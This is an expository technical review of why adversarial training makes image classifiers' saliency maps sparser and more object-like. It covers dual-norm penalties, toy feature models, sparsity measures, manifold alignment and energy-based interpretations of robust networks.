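Someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do. An experimenter could test this by showing participants an image with its saliency map and asking them to guess the model's answer. A harder version would ask whether the answer would change if someone covered a certain part of the image. The experimenter would need maps from a standard and an adversarially trained network and, for each network, a group of participants who see only the images. Without those groups, it would be hard to tell how much the maps helped, because an adversarially trained network may be easier to predict even without them. If it relies more on features that people can see, participants may be able to guess its answers from the image alone.

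None of the studies above includes such a task. Ross and Doshi-Velez came closest. They asked participants to guess what a reasonable classifier would answer and compared those guesses with the model's actual output. The recognition rates of Feather and colleagues also measure agreement between people and a model, but participants in both studies saw synthetic or altered images, not saliency maps. Bhusal and colleagues showed participants saliency maps from adversarially trained networks but asked only for opinions about them.

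## Why does adversarial training make saliency maps sparser?

Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget tends to make saliency maps sparser, largely because it acts as a penalty on the sum of the absolute values in the input gradient. A sparse map has large values at only a few pixels, rather than all over the image as in a noisy map. Students in the user study by Bhusal and colleagues complained that the standard network's maps were too noisy.

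### The penalty inside the worst case

Write $g = \nabla_x L(x)$ for the input gradient of the loss. For a small perturbation, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i \delta_i g_i$$

The attacker can't change the clean loss $L(x)$, so all that matters is the sum. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker sets each $\delta_i$ separately. The best choice is $\varepsilon$ with the sign of $g_i$, which adds $\varepsilon|g_i|$ to the loss. Under an ℓ2 budget, a larger change to one pixel leaves less for the others, and the sum is largest when $\delta$ points in the same direction as $g$. The two cases give

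$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon\|g\|_1 \qquad\qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon\|g\|_2$$

where $\|g\|_1$, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, give the general rule: an ℓp budget leads to a penalty on the ℓq norm of the gradient, with $1/p + 1/q = 1$. Mathematicians call this the dual norm. Minimizing the worst-case loss is therefore roughly the same as minimizing the clean loss plus a penalty on the size of the input gradient, and the attacker's norm determines how to measure that size.

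The choice of norm strongly affects sparsity. A gradient with a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere has an ℓ2 norm of 1, and so does a gradient spread evenly over all 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 image, with each entry equal to $1/\sqrt{3072}$. An ℓ2 attacker therefore does equal damage in both cases. But the even gradient has an ℓ1 norm of about 55, compared with 1 for the single-entry gradient, so an ℓ∞ attacker does about 55 times as much damage to a network with the even gradient. The ℓ1 penalty also pulls every nonzero entry toward zero with the same force, whereas the ℓ2 penalty pulls less on smaller entries, so under ℓ2 small values can remain all over the image.

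Gong and colleagues derived a different attack, which limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation within each patch of the image. The matching penalty adds up the gradient's length patch by patch, which favors maps where whole patches are either active or blank.

Standard networks start training with spread-out gradients. The usual random initialization gives a unit with $d$ inputs weights of typical size $1/\sqrt{d}$, and $d$ such values have an ℓ1 norm of about $\sqrt{d}$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the gradient's ℓ1 norm grows as $\sqrt{d}$ at initialization for many common architectures, and found in experiments that it still grows with image size after training. They also found that the last few points of test accuracy came with much larger gradients. The scattered values do no harm on clean images, so ordinary training does little to remove them.

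### How far to trust the approximation

Gong and colleagues bound the error of the first-order formula by $\lambda\varepsilon^2/2$, where $\lambda$ limits how fast the gradient can change and $\varepsilon$ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation. With the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, that length can reach 1.74, so the bound is useful only if the loss is nearly linear. FGSM training fails at this budget because the loss doesn't stay that close to linear, and PGD training also has to lower the loss at points the formula misses.

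Still, the first-order term seems to account for most of the damage attacks do in practice. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that its predictions closely matched the measured damage, and that a gradient penalty also protected networks against multi-step attacks. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), an ImageNet network trained only on clean images with an ℓ1 gradient penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of state-of-the-art adversarial training.

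This penalty applies to the gradient of the loss, while a saliency map usually shows the gradient of a class score. With two classes, the loss gradient equals the gradient of the score difference multiplied by $-(1 - p_y)$. A network can therefore reduce the penalty by raising $p_y$, its confidence in the correct class, without making the score gradient any sparser. The penalty should favor sparse maps most strongly on images where $p_y$ is low.

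### The exact result for a linear model

For logistic regression, the first-order approximation is exact for the margin. As in the two-pixel example, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation lowers the margin $y\,w^\top x$ by exactly $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, at any budget. The formula is slightly off for the loss because the loss is a curved function of the margin. In the example, with weights (2, −1), the loss gradient is (−0.755, 0.378), with an ℓ1 norm of 1.133. The formula gives a loss of 0.587 under attack, which is 0.011 too low. At half the budget the error is 0.003, about a quarter as large, as expected for an error that grows with $\varepsilon^2$. An ℓ2 attacker with the same budget of 0.1 would lower the margin by only 0.1 × √5 = 0.224, compared with 0.3 for the ℓ∞ attacker.

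The term $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ looks like the ordinary ℓ1 penalty that statisticians add to the loss to get sparse weights, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that adversarial training subtracts it from the margin, inside the loss. Its pull on a weight toward zero is therefore $\varepsilon$ times the slope of the loss, which is $0.5\varepsilon$ when the worst-case margin is 0 and less than $0.01\varepsilon$ when the margin is 5. This pull fades once the model classifies an example safely, while an ordinary penalty's pull does not. In their MNIST experiments, adversarial training worked well with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, but an ordinary ℓ1 penalty on the first layer, with a coefficient of just 0.0025, left the network stuck at more than 5% error on its training data. They also noticed in 2014 that the weights of their adversarially trained network were more localized and easier to interpret.

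### One strong feature and a hundred weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues built a small classification problem that shows which features a model still uses under the penalty. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p = 0.95$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the $d$ weak features is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. With $\eta = 0.4$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 66% of the time.

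With $d = 100$, the weak features together predict the label much better than the strong one does. Their average has mean $0.4y$ and standard deviation 0.1, so its sign is right 99.997% of the time. But an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of $\varepsilon = 0.8$ can move every weak feature by 0.8 against the label. The average then has mean $-0.4y$, and its sign is almost always wrong. The same attack can only move the strong feature from 1 to 0.2, so its sign doesn't change.

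The table compares a classifier that averages the weak features with one that uses only the strong feature. Both weight vectors have a Euclidean length of 1.

| | Averages the weak features | Uses the strong feature |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the strong feature | 0 | 1 |
| Weight on each weak feature | 0.1 | 0 |
| ℓ1 norm of the weights | 10 | 1 |
| Mean margin, clean | 4 | 0.9 |
| Mean margin, under attack | −4 | 0.1 |
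| Accuracy, clean | 99.997% | 95% |
| Accuracy, under attack | 0.003% | 95% |

The attack lowers each margin by 0.8 times the ℓ1 norm, which is 8 for the averaging classifier and 0.8 for the other.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that training leads to classifiers much like these. They used a linear support vector machine, whose training loss penalizes examples with a margin below 1. Ordinary training gives every weak feature the same weight, possibly with some weight on the strong feature too. The resulting classifier has more than 99% accuracy on clean data and less than 1% under attack. Adversarial training sets all the weak weights to zero and gives 95% accuracy in both cases. For each unit of weight, a weak feature adds 0.4 to the average margin but lets the attacker subtract 0.8, so any weight on it lowers the average margin under attack. The strong feature adds 0.9, which is more than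 the attacker can subtract.

The gradient of a linear score is its weight vector, so a saliency map of either classifier shows its weights. We can draw the map as a row of 101 squares, one per feature, with brighter squares for larger weights. For the averaging classifier, the first square is black and the other hundred are equally bright. With adversarial training, the first square is white and the rest are black.

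Both maps describe their classifiers correctly. The sparse one looks cleaner because its classifier ignores a hundred features that together predict the label almost perfectly. Ignoring them causes many more mistakes on clean data. No training method can avoid this trade-off here. Tsipras and colleagues showed that a classifier with an error rate of $e$ on clean data has an accuracy of at most $19e$ under this attack, so one with 99% accuracy on clean data has at most 19% under attack.

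The same pattern appeared in real data, in a linear classifier that told handwritten 5s from 7s. With ordinary training, the classifier gave weight to pixels that barely correlated with the label. After adversarial training at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, it used only pixels whose correlation exceeded a threshold, and the ℓ1 norm of its weights fell from 41.08 to 13.69. The published accuracies for this experiment need some caution. The adversarially trained classifier reportedly scored 70.05% on clean test images and 74.65% under attack, but the second figure can't exceed the first because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. In a further test, ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels gave more robustness than adversarial training, which supports the view that much of adversarial training's effect comes from dropping weak features.

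### Measuring sparsity

The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality, treats a saliency map as a distribution of wealth among pixels. Sort the absolute values of the $N$ entries from smallest to largest and call them $v_{(1)}, \dots, v_{(N)}$. Then

$$G(v) = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{v_{(k)}}{\|v\|_1}\cdot\frac{N-k+\tfrac12}{N}$$

The index is 0 if all entries are equal and close to 1 if a single entry has the entire total. For the two maps above, it is 0.01 and 0.99. Hoyer sparsity compares the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms instead, and also runs from 0 to 1:

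$$H(v) = \frac{\sqrt N - \|v\|_1/\|v\|_2}{\sqrt N - 1}$$

A simpler measure, thresholded sparsity, is the share of entries whose absolute value is below some threshold $\tau$.

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures against six criteria. Under two of these criteria, moving some value from a large entry to a smaller one should reduce sparsity, and multiplying all entries by the same number should leave it unchanged. Only the Gini index met all six. Hoyer sparsity failed only one, because joining a vector to a copy of itself slightly changes its score, but this hardly matters for images with thousands of pixels. Threshold-based measures depend heavily on the chosen threshold.

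Adversarial training penalizes the size of the gradient, so it can raise thresholded sparsity (the share of values below a threshold) just by making every value smaller. For example, a map with the values (4, 2, 1, 1) has a Gini index of 0.31 and a Hoyer sparsity of 0.29, and none of its values is below a threshold of 0.5. Dividing the map by ten leaves both indices unchanged but puts all four values below the threshold, which raises thresholded sparsity from 0% to 100%. A viewer wouldn't notice this change, because the software rescales the brightness of the map. Only a measure that ignores scale can show that the pattern itself has become more concentrated.

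### From weights to attributions

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, generalized the argument about weak features to a class of one-layer models that includes logistic regression. They shifted each feature so that its average is $a_i$ for one label and $-a_i$ for the other, and called $|a_i|$ the feature's strength. Then they calculated how a single step of adversarial training changes the weights on average. For a feature with positive $a_i$ and a positive weight that is independent of the other features once the label is known, the expected change is at most

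$$s\,(a_i - \varepsilon)$$

where $s$ is the average slope of the loss on the attacked examples and is never negative. If the budget exceeds the feature's strength, the weight shrinks on average, and it shrinks faster the larger the gap. If the feature is stronger than the budget, a small weight can grow. A weight with the wrong sign shrinks at a rate of at least $s(|a_i| + \varepsilon)$. In the toy problem, the strengths are 0.4 and 0.9 and the budget is 0.8, so the weak weights shrink and the strong one can grow.

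The slope $s$ is large early in training, when the model makes many errors, so most of this pruning should happen then. The theorem covers one step rather than the finished model. A weight of exactly zero also grows again in the direction of its feature, so in practice weak weights should hover near zero.

For these models, sparse weights lead to sparse attributions. Chalasani and colleagues showed that Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score proportional to $(x_i - x'_i)\,w_i$, where $x'$ is the baseline, so a feature with zero weight scores zero. They also showed that, for one-layer models with a convex loss, the adversarial loss exactly equals the clean loss plus the largest ℓ1 norm that Integrated Gradients can produce between the image and any point within the budget. Adversarial training of such a model therefore penalizes the total attribution, whatever the budget. In the two-pixel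 example, the attack raises the loss by 0.124, which Integrated Gradients divides into 0.083 for the first pixel and 0.041 for the second.

They then measured the effect on deep networks, which the theorem doesn't cover, and on logistic regression for two tabular datasets. For each dataset, they also trained a model on clean data with an ℓ1 penalty on the weights. The table shows how much each method raised the average Gini index of Integrated Gradients compared with ordinary training, and by how many percentage points it lowered clean accuracy.

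| Dataset | Model | Gini gain, adversarial | Gini gain, ℓ1 penalty | Accuracy lost, adversarial | Accuracy lost, ℓ1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Deep | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Deep | 0.06 | 0.008 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.57 | 1.51 |
| Mushroom | Logistic | 0.06 | 0.06 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Spambase | Logistic | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The weight penalty works about as well as adversarial training in the logistic models, as the theory predicts, but it does much less in the deep networks. A deep network can have many zero weights and still respond to every pixel, because each pixel reaches the output along many paths. An ℓ∞ attack acts on the input, so adversarial training penalizes the network's sensitivity to the pixels themselves. DeepSHAP, an attribution method that compares the network's activations with those for a baseline,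 gave similar results on the two sets of gray images, with gains of 0.06 and 0.08 for adversarial training and less than 0.01 for the weight penalty.

The gains in sparsity are moderate on a scale from 0 to 1. On MNIST, this is partly because most pixels are black, so even the standard network's attributions are quite sparse. On CIFAR-10, the budget was only 1/255, an eighth of the usual one, which also explains why adversarial training reduced accuracy so little. Adversarial training can therefore make attributions somewhat sparser with a much smaller loss of accuracy than full robustness requires.

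### A theorem for networks with a hidden layer

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a result about fully trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They studied a close relative of Madry's objective that is easier to analyze. With two classes labeled 0 and 1, let $f(x)$ be the network's output. For an image with label 0, the attacker wants to raise the output, and for an image with label 1, to lower it. The nonlocal total variation, $\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(f)$, is the average of how far the attacker can move the output in the harmful direction, divided by $\varepsilon$:

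$$\frac{\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} f(x+\delta) - f(x)}{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for label 0,} \qquad \frac{f(x) - \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} f(x+\delta)}{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for label 1}$$

Total variation is a standard tool in image processing that measures how much a function rises and falls. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) had already interpreted adversarial training as a penalty of this kind. Lunk and colleagues train the network to minimize

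$$\text{clean loss} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(f) + \lambda R(\theta)$$

where $R(\theta)$ is half the sum of the squared weights, a common penalty known as weight decay. If the loss is $|f(x) - y|$ and the output stays between 0 and 1, the first two terms add up to exactly the adversarial loss. For label 0, for instance, the clean loss is $f(x)$ and the worst loss is the maximum of $f$ within the budget, and the total variation term supplies the difference. With cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss that most classifiers use, the two objectives are no longer equal.

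When the budget $\varepsilon$ is very small, $f$ is almost linear within the box, and an ℓ∞ attacker can move the output by about $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x f\|_1$. The total variation then approaches the average ℓ1 norm of the output's gradient. A saliency map shows this gradient rather than the gradient of the loss, and the penalty on it doesn't weaken as the network becomes more confident, as a penalty on the loss gradient would.

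The theorem describes what happens to the trained network in a limit:

1. The number of training examples $n$ grows without bound, and the hidden layer becomes wider.
2. The budget $\varepsilon$ and the weight-decay coefficient $\lambda$ shrink to zero, with their ratio $\lambda/\varepsilon$ approaching a positive number $\alpha$. They must shrink slowly enough. One valid choice is $\varepsilon = \lambda = n^{-1/3}$ with as many hidden units as training examples.
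3. For each $n$, training finds a network that minimizes the objective.
4. Some subsequence of these networks converges to a function with the lowest achievable expected loss on clean data. Among all functions with that loss, it has the smallest value of

$$\text{average of }\|\nabla_x f\|_1 \;+\; \alpha\,[f]$$

The term $[f]$ measures the complexity of the function $f$. It is the smallest weight decay penalty with which an infinitely wide network could represent $f$. For a linear model, the expression reduces to $\|w\|_1 + \alpha\|w\|_2$.

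As the perturbation budget approaches zero, even a small loss of accuracy raises the training objective more than reducing the penalty can lower it. The penalty therefore only affects the choice among equally accurate functions, and it favors one whose gradient has a small ℓ1 norm. Lunk and colleagues illustrate this with points in a square where labels in the central region are random, with both classes equally likely, so the boundary between the classes can run anywhere in that region without affecting the expected accuracy. Ordinary training produced a very winding boundary, while training against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks produced a short, simple one. The ℓ∞ boundary ran roughly parallel to the axes, so the gradient had close to one nonzero entry, whereas the ℓ2 boundary ran diagonally, so both entries were nonzero.

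The theorem's assumptions differ from normal practice, in which engineers train deep networks on many classes, using Madry's objective with cross-entropy and a fixed budget, and can't be sure of finding a minimum. The proof also assumes that data can occur everywhere in the input space, while natural images occupy only a small part of it. Lunk and colleagues expect the result to extend to multiple classes and to some deep residual networks, but they haven't proved either. Because the theorem concerns budgets approaching zero, it doesn't predict how sparsity changes as the budget grows.

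### Does the effect depend on the attacker's norm?

The experiments go beyond the setting of the theorem. Lunk and colleagues first trained networks with one hidden layer to distinguish frogs from ships in CIFAR-10. Hoyer sparsity was about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay. It rose to 0.20 with adversarial training and 0.22 with their own objective, even though both used cross-entropy. The similar results make it more plausible that the theorem is relevant to ordinary adversarial training.

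They then trained ResNet18 on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 with a range of ℓ∞ budgets, using five random seeds per budget. For ImageNet, they used ResNet50 models that other researchers had trained. On both datasets, the gradient's ℓ1 norm was smaller and its thresholded sparsity higher at larger budgets. Smaller gradients alone could cause either change, but Hoyer sparsity, which doesn't depend on the gradient's scale, rose as well, so the values also became more concentrated. Even small budgets gave sparser gradients, with clean accuracy close to that of the standard model.

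Very few values in the saliency maps were exactly zero, though in the ResNet50 trained with a budget of 1/255, most were very close to zero. "Sparse" here means that a small share of the pixels dominates the map, but deleting the rest would still discard some of the gradient.

The theory also leaves part of the pattern unexplained. When there are many classes, its penalty applies to each class's score only on images of that class. Yet Lunk and colleagues found a similar effect when they computed gradients for the wrong classes, though they tried this on only one image. For a picture of a hummingbird, the adversarially trained networks gave sparser and more structured maps for "goldfish" and "tennis ball" than the standard network did. The researchers suggest that the theory could cover this case if the classes overlap enough, which seems doubtful for hummingbirds and tennis balls.

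The most informative comparison is with training against ℓ2 attacks. When Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet18 this way, the ℓ1 norm of the gradients changed, but their Hoyer sparsity stayed about the same, falling slightly at larger attack budgets. Stronger weight decay without attacks also had little effect on sparsity. These results are what the dual-norm calculation predicts, and they show that not every form of robust training makes maps sparse. Sparsity also can't be the only reason people find the gradients of robust networks readable, since the gradients of ℓ2-trained networks follow the outlines of objects too.

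## Why do the gradients resemble the object?

The most likely reason is that adversarial training mostly removes a network's sensitivity to changes that never occur in real images. The remaining gradient consists largely of changes that could occur, such as a sharper edge or different shading, and these look like parts of the object. Sparsity can't be the reason, since networks trained against ℓ2 perturbations show the resemblance too.

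There are at least three other explanations. One is geometric and links the resemblance to the distance between an image and the decision boundary. Another is that a robust classifier implicitly learns what images look like, and a third is that the attack builds in knowledge about human vision.

### Distance to the decision boundary

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measured how much a saliency map resembles its image by their alignment:

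$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, g\rangle|}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_x z_c(x)$$

Here $c$ is the predicted class, and the inner product $\langle x, g\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries in the image and the gradient. The alignment is largest when the gradient is a multiple of the image and zero when the two are at right angles.

For a linear classifier with two classes and no bias, the alignment equals the Euclidean distance from the image to the decision boundary. The shortest path to the boundary runs along the weight vector $w$, and a step of length $t$ in that direction changes the score by $t\|w\|_2$. Reaching the boundary, where the score is zero, therefore takes a step of length $|w^\top x|/\|w\|_2$, which is the alignment. In the two-pixel example, with weights (2, −1) and image (0.5, 0.5), the alignment is 0.5/√5 = 0.224. One step of ordinary training raises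 it to 0.295, and one step of adversarial training raises it to 0.315.

The equality also holds for some nonlinear networks. With two classes, it is enough that doubling the brightness of the image doubles every score, and likewise for any other positive factor. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property. With biases, each score splits into two parts:

$$z_c(x) = \langle x, \nabla_x z_c(x)\rangle + \beta_c(x)$$

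The term $\beta_c$ collects the contribution of the biases. It can keep an image far from the boundary without any resemblance between gradient and image. With many classes there is a further complication, because the distance to the boundary depends on the difference between the scores of the predicted class and its nearest rival, while a saliency map usually shows the gradient of only one score. Etmann and colleagues proved a bound that includes both effects. Let $g_d$ be the gradient of the score difference, $\beta_d$ its bias part, and $\tilde\rho$ the distance to the boundary according to a linear approximation. A bar marks a vector rescaled to length 1. Then

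$$\tilde\rho(x) \;\le\; \alpha(x) + \|x\|_2\,\|\bar g_d - \bar g\|_2 + \frac{|\beta_d|}{\|g_d\|_2}$$

A large distance forces a large alignment only if the other two terms are small.

To test the relation, Etmann and colleagues trained networks of varying robustness by penalizing the squared length of the loss gradient rather than by using PGD. They trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet50 at seven penalty strengths on ImageNet, then attacked 1,000 images per network. On both datasets, networks with a larger median distance to the boundary also had a larger median alignment, although on MNIST the alignment leveled off at a distance of about 2.4. Near that distance, the gradient's share of the score difference fell from nearly all to less than half, and the biases accounted for the rest. On ImageNet, the gradient's share rose from about 40% to almost 100% as the penalty grew,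 so the networks became more like the linear model, which strengthened the relation.

The relation was much weaker for individual images. Images farther from the boundary had clearly higher alignment within a single MNIST network, but there was no visible correlation within a single ImageNet network. The inner product on ImageNet was also negative about as often as positive, and the median alignment rose only because the values spread more widely around zero.

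Alignment is also a poor measure of what people see. For a photograph whose pixel values have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, a blank saliency map, with the same value everywhere, would reach 89% of the maximum alignment. If the mean brightness were subtracted from the photograph, the same map would score zero. Etmann and colleagues acknowledge that alignment depends on such choices. The linear case is also limited as an explanation, because a linear model has the same gradient for every image and so can't follow the object in each one. A map that changes with the image requires a nonlinear network, and on ImageNet the image-by-image relation disappears in such networks.

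### Changes that never occur in real images

Most possible images look like static. Real photographs lie near a much smaller surface within the space of all images, which researchers call the data manifold. At any photograph, a few directions run along this surface and lead to other realistic images, while all the others lead away from it. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, split the input gradient $g$ of a model output $f$ into a part along the surface, $g_{\text{on}}$, and a part at right angles to it, $g_{\text{off}}$. They did the same with random noise $u$, and defined two ratios:

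$$\rho_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\right]} \qquad\qquad \rho_2 = \frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|_2^2}{\|g\|_2^2}$$

When $\rho_1$ is small, the model is off-manifold robust, which means that noise leading away from realistic images accounts for little of the change in its output. When $\rho_2$ is small, the model has on-manifold gradient alignment, which means that its gradient points mostly toward other realistic images.

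The two ratios are provably equal when the noise is normally distributed and its standard deviation $\sigma$ approaches zero. For tiny noise $u$, the output changes by $g^\top u$, whose average square is $\sigma^2\|g\|_2^2$. For the off-manifold part of the noise, the average square is $\sigma^2\|g_{\text{off}}\|_2^2$, and dividing the second by the first gives $\rho_2$. The theorem is close to a restatement, but it is useful because it turns a question about what gradients look like into one about which noise a model resists. With larger noise, the equality depends on how curved the surface is, because a long step away from a curved surface can land on another part of it.

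Suppose that real images in the two-pixel example are always uniformly gray, so both pixels are equal. The manifold is then the diagonal line, and the weights (2, −1) split into (0.5, 0.5) along it and (1.5, −1.5) at right angles to it. The off-manifold part has 90% of the squared length. An ordinary training step adds a multiple of the image (0.5, 0.5), which lies on the diagonal, so it can't change the off-manifold part. The adversarial step uses the image (0.40, 0.60), which is off the diagonal, so it shrinks the off-manifold part to (1.455, −1.455). The off-manifold share of the squared length falls to 83% after the ordinary step and 80% after the adversarial one.

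Neither an attack nor a penalty on gradient length uses the location of the manifold, yet training affects the two parts of the gradient differently. Srinivas and colleagues attribute the difference to the rest of the training objective. A network needs to react to some on-manifold changes to tell the classes apart, so reducing $g_{\text{on}}$ raises the classification loss. Reducing $g_{\text{off}}$ doesn't raise the loss on real images, so training can remove it first. In linear regression with weight decay, the off-manifold part disappears completely if the images lie in a linear subspace, because the optimal weights are a weighted sum of the training images. For deep networks, Srinivas and colleagues support the explanation with experiments but don't prove it.

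The internal structure of a robust network doesn't have to follow the data as its input gradients do. Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar (2025), in *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*, studied networks in which linear boundaries switch the units on and off. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the directions of these boundaries matched the main directions of variation in the data less closely after PGD training than after ordinary training. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the boundaries are not input gradients.

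### Object and background

A gradient can stay on the manifold without following the object, because real photographs also differ in their backgrounds. It could point toward realistic images and still highlight the grass behind a dog. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image's pixels into a signal, which is informative about the label, and a distractor, which is statistically independent of it. If cats and dogs appear in front of the same range of backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. Formally, the signal is the smallest set of pixels whose removal leaves nothing that depends on the label.

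They then consider the Bayes optimal classifier, which outputs the true probability of each class given the image. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x \log p(y\mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x\mid y) - \sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla_x \log p(x\mid j)$$

At a background pixel, every class has the same derivative $d$ on the right-hand side. The probabilities sum to 1, so the gradient there is $d - d = 0$, and it is nonzero only on the signal. The ideal classifier's saliency map would show the animal and leave the background blank.

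The definition is slightly too weak for the proof. Suppose that the label depends only on whether two random black-or-white pixels match. Either pixel alone is independent of the label, so the definition counts one of them as a distractor, but the ideal classifier must use both. For the derivatives to cancel, the background must also carry no information about the label once we know the object.

Some datasets have no useful division between signal and distractor. In MNIST, the background is empty and the whole digit is informative, so there is no distractor. In a dataset with many diverse classes, the background often helps to identify the class, for example when photographs of deep space are mixed with ordinary ones. The background is then part of the signal, and even the ideal classifier's gradient would highlight it. The theorem therefore can't explain why gradients would single out the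 object on a dataset like ImageNet.

Srinivas and colleagues made a dataset with a known distractor by placing the letter A above or below each MNIST digit. They then added noise to only the digit or only the letter. A standard network already resisted noise on the letter better than noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a network trained against ℓ2 attacks. This fits the theory, although a fixed letter is far easier to ignore than the background of a photograph.

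In the toy problem with one strong and a hundred weak features, by contrast, all 101 features carry information about the label, and the weak features vary in every direction, so there is no off-manifold part to remove. Tsipras and colleagues point out that the Bayes optimal classifier for this problem is not robust. Adversarial training makes the saliency map cleaner here by discarding useful information, whereas removing off-manifold sensitivity need not reduce accuracy.

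### A diffusion model as the yardstick

The Bayes optimal classifier for photographs is unknown, so Srinivas and colleagues compared a classifier's gradient with the score estimated by a diffusion model instead. The score (different from a class score) is the gradient of the log density of the noisy data, and it gives the direction in which an image becomes more typical of the data. If $D(x,\sigma)$ is the diffusion model's denoised version of $x$ at noise level $\sigma$, then $(D(x,\sigma)-x)/\sigma^2$ estimates the score. They used LPIPS to measure how similar this estimate looks to the classifier's gradient. LPIPS compares the activations of a standard image network and agrees well with human judgments of similarity.

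On CIFAR-10, they trained ResNet18 networks at many strengths by several methods, including a gradient penalty, training on noisy images and PGD with an ℓ2 budget, and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. To find the manifold, they trained an autoencoder that compresses each image to 128 numbers and rebuilds it, which gives 128 on-manifold directions at every image. They then compared how much the classifier's output changed for on-manifold and off-manifold noise of the same length. Their results fall into three regimes:

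| Regime | Off-manifold sensitivity | On-manifold sensitivity | Accuracy | Similarity to the diffusion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High at first, then falling | Roughly constant | High | Low, then rising |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Below on-manifold sensitivity | Roughly constant | Still high | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Falls further | Falls | Drops steeply | Falls |

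The methods showed the same pattern. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, where PGD took three steps, each two-thirds of the budget, similarity and accuracy also declined once training became too strong. The regimes depend on the measured sensitivities rather than a fixed budget, so a budget too large for one dataset may suit another. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that robustness benchmarks, which reward resistance in all directions, should not encourage models to be more robust than the ideal classifier.

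The evidence for the manifold itself is less direct than the table may suggest. Of the 3,072 directions in a CIFAR-10 image, 128 are on the manifold and 2,944 are off it. A network is equally sensitive to on-manifold and off-manifold noise of the same small length when only 128/3,072, or 4.2%, of its gradient's squared length is on the manifold. A network can therefore be more sensitive to on-manifold noise in this test while its gradient still lies mostly off the manifold. The comparison with the diffusion model avoids this problem and is the stronger evidence. But the score describes whole images, including their backgrounds, so a gradient that resembles it is not necessarily confined to the signal. Srinivas and colleagues also chose the noise levels, 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 1.2 for the small ImageNet images, to make the scores look as good as possible, though they chose them before measuring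 any similarities.

### Does a robust classifier learn what images look like?

A classifier only has to learn which label belongs to an image. Its class scores can also define a probability density over images, as in energy-based models, which give each image a number called its energy and treat low-energy images as likely. For a classifier, the definitions are

$$E(x) = -\log\sum_c e^{z_c(x)}, \qquad p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}$$

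where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The density of images within class $c$ is proportional to $e^{z_c(x)}$, so the gradient of its logarithm is $\nabla_x z_c$. Under this reading, a plain gradient map shows exactly how to make the image more typical of the class. If the density were realistic, the map would show realistic features of the object.

Ordinary training gives no reason to expect a realistic density. Adding the same function $h(x)$ to every class score changes the energy and every score's gradient, but it leaves the softmax probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Madry's adversarial loss depends on the same probabilities, so it doesn't determine $h$ either. If adversarial training improves the density, the improvement must come from the network's architecture or the way training proceeds.

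Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, used energy to explain why robust classifiers can generate images. They found that adversarial training flattens the energy around real data. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, found that untargeted attacks lower an image's energy, while targeted attacks raise it. An image altered by an untargeted attack can therefore be more typical than a real photograph under the classifier's own density, which is a sign that the density is wrong.

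In the follow-up paper *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models*, Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2025) tracked the energy difference between each training image and its attacked version. The difference usually stays small during adversarial training, but it jumps when single-step training fails and the network loses its resistance to PGD. Methods that produce more robust networks also tend to reduce the difference. These results link robustness to a smooth energy surface, but smoothness alone doesn't give the gradient a recognizable shape, since a perfectly flat surface has zero gradient.

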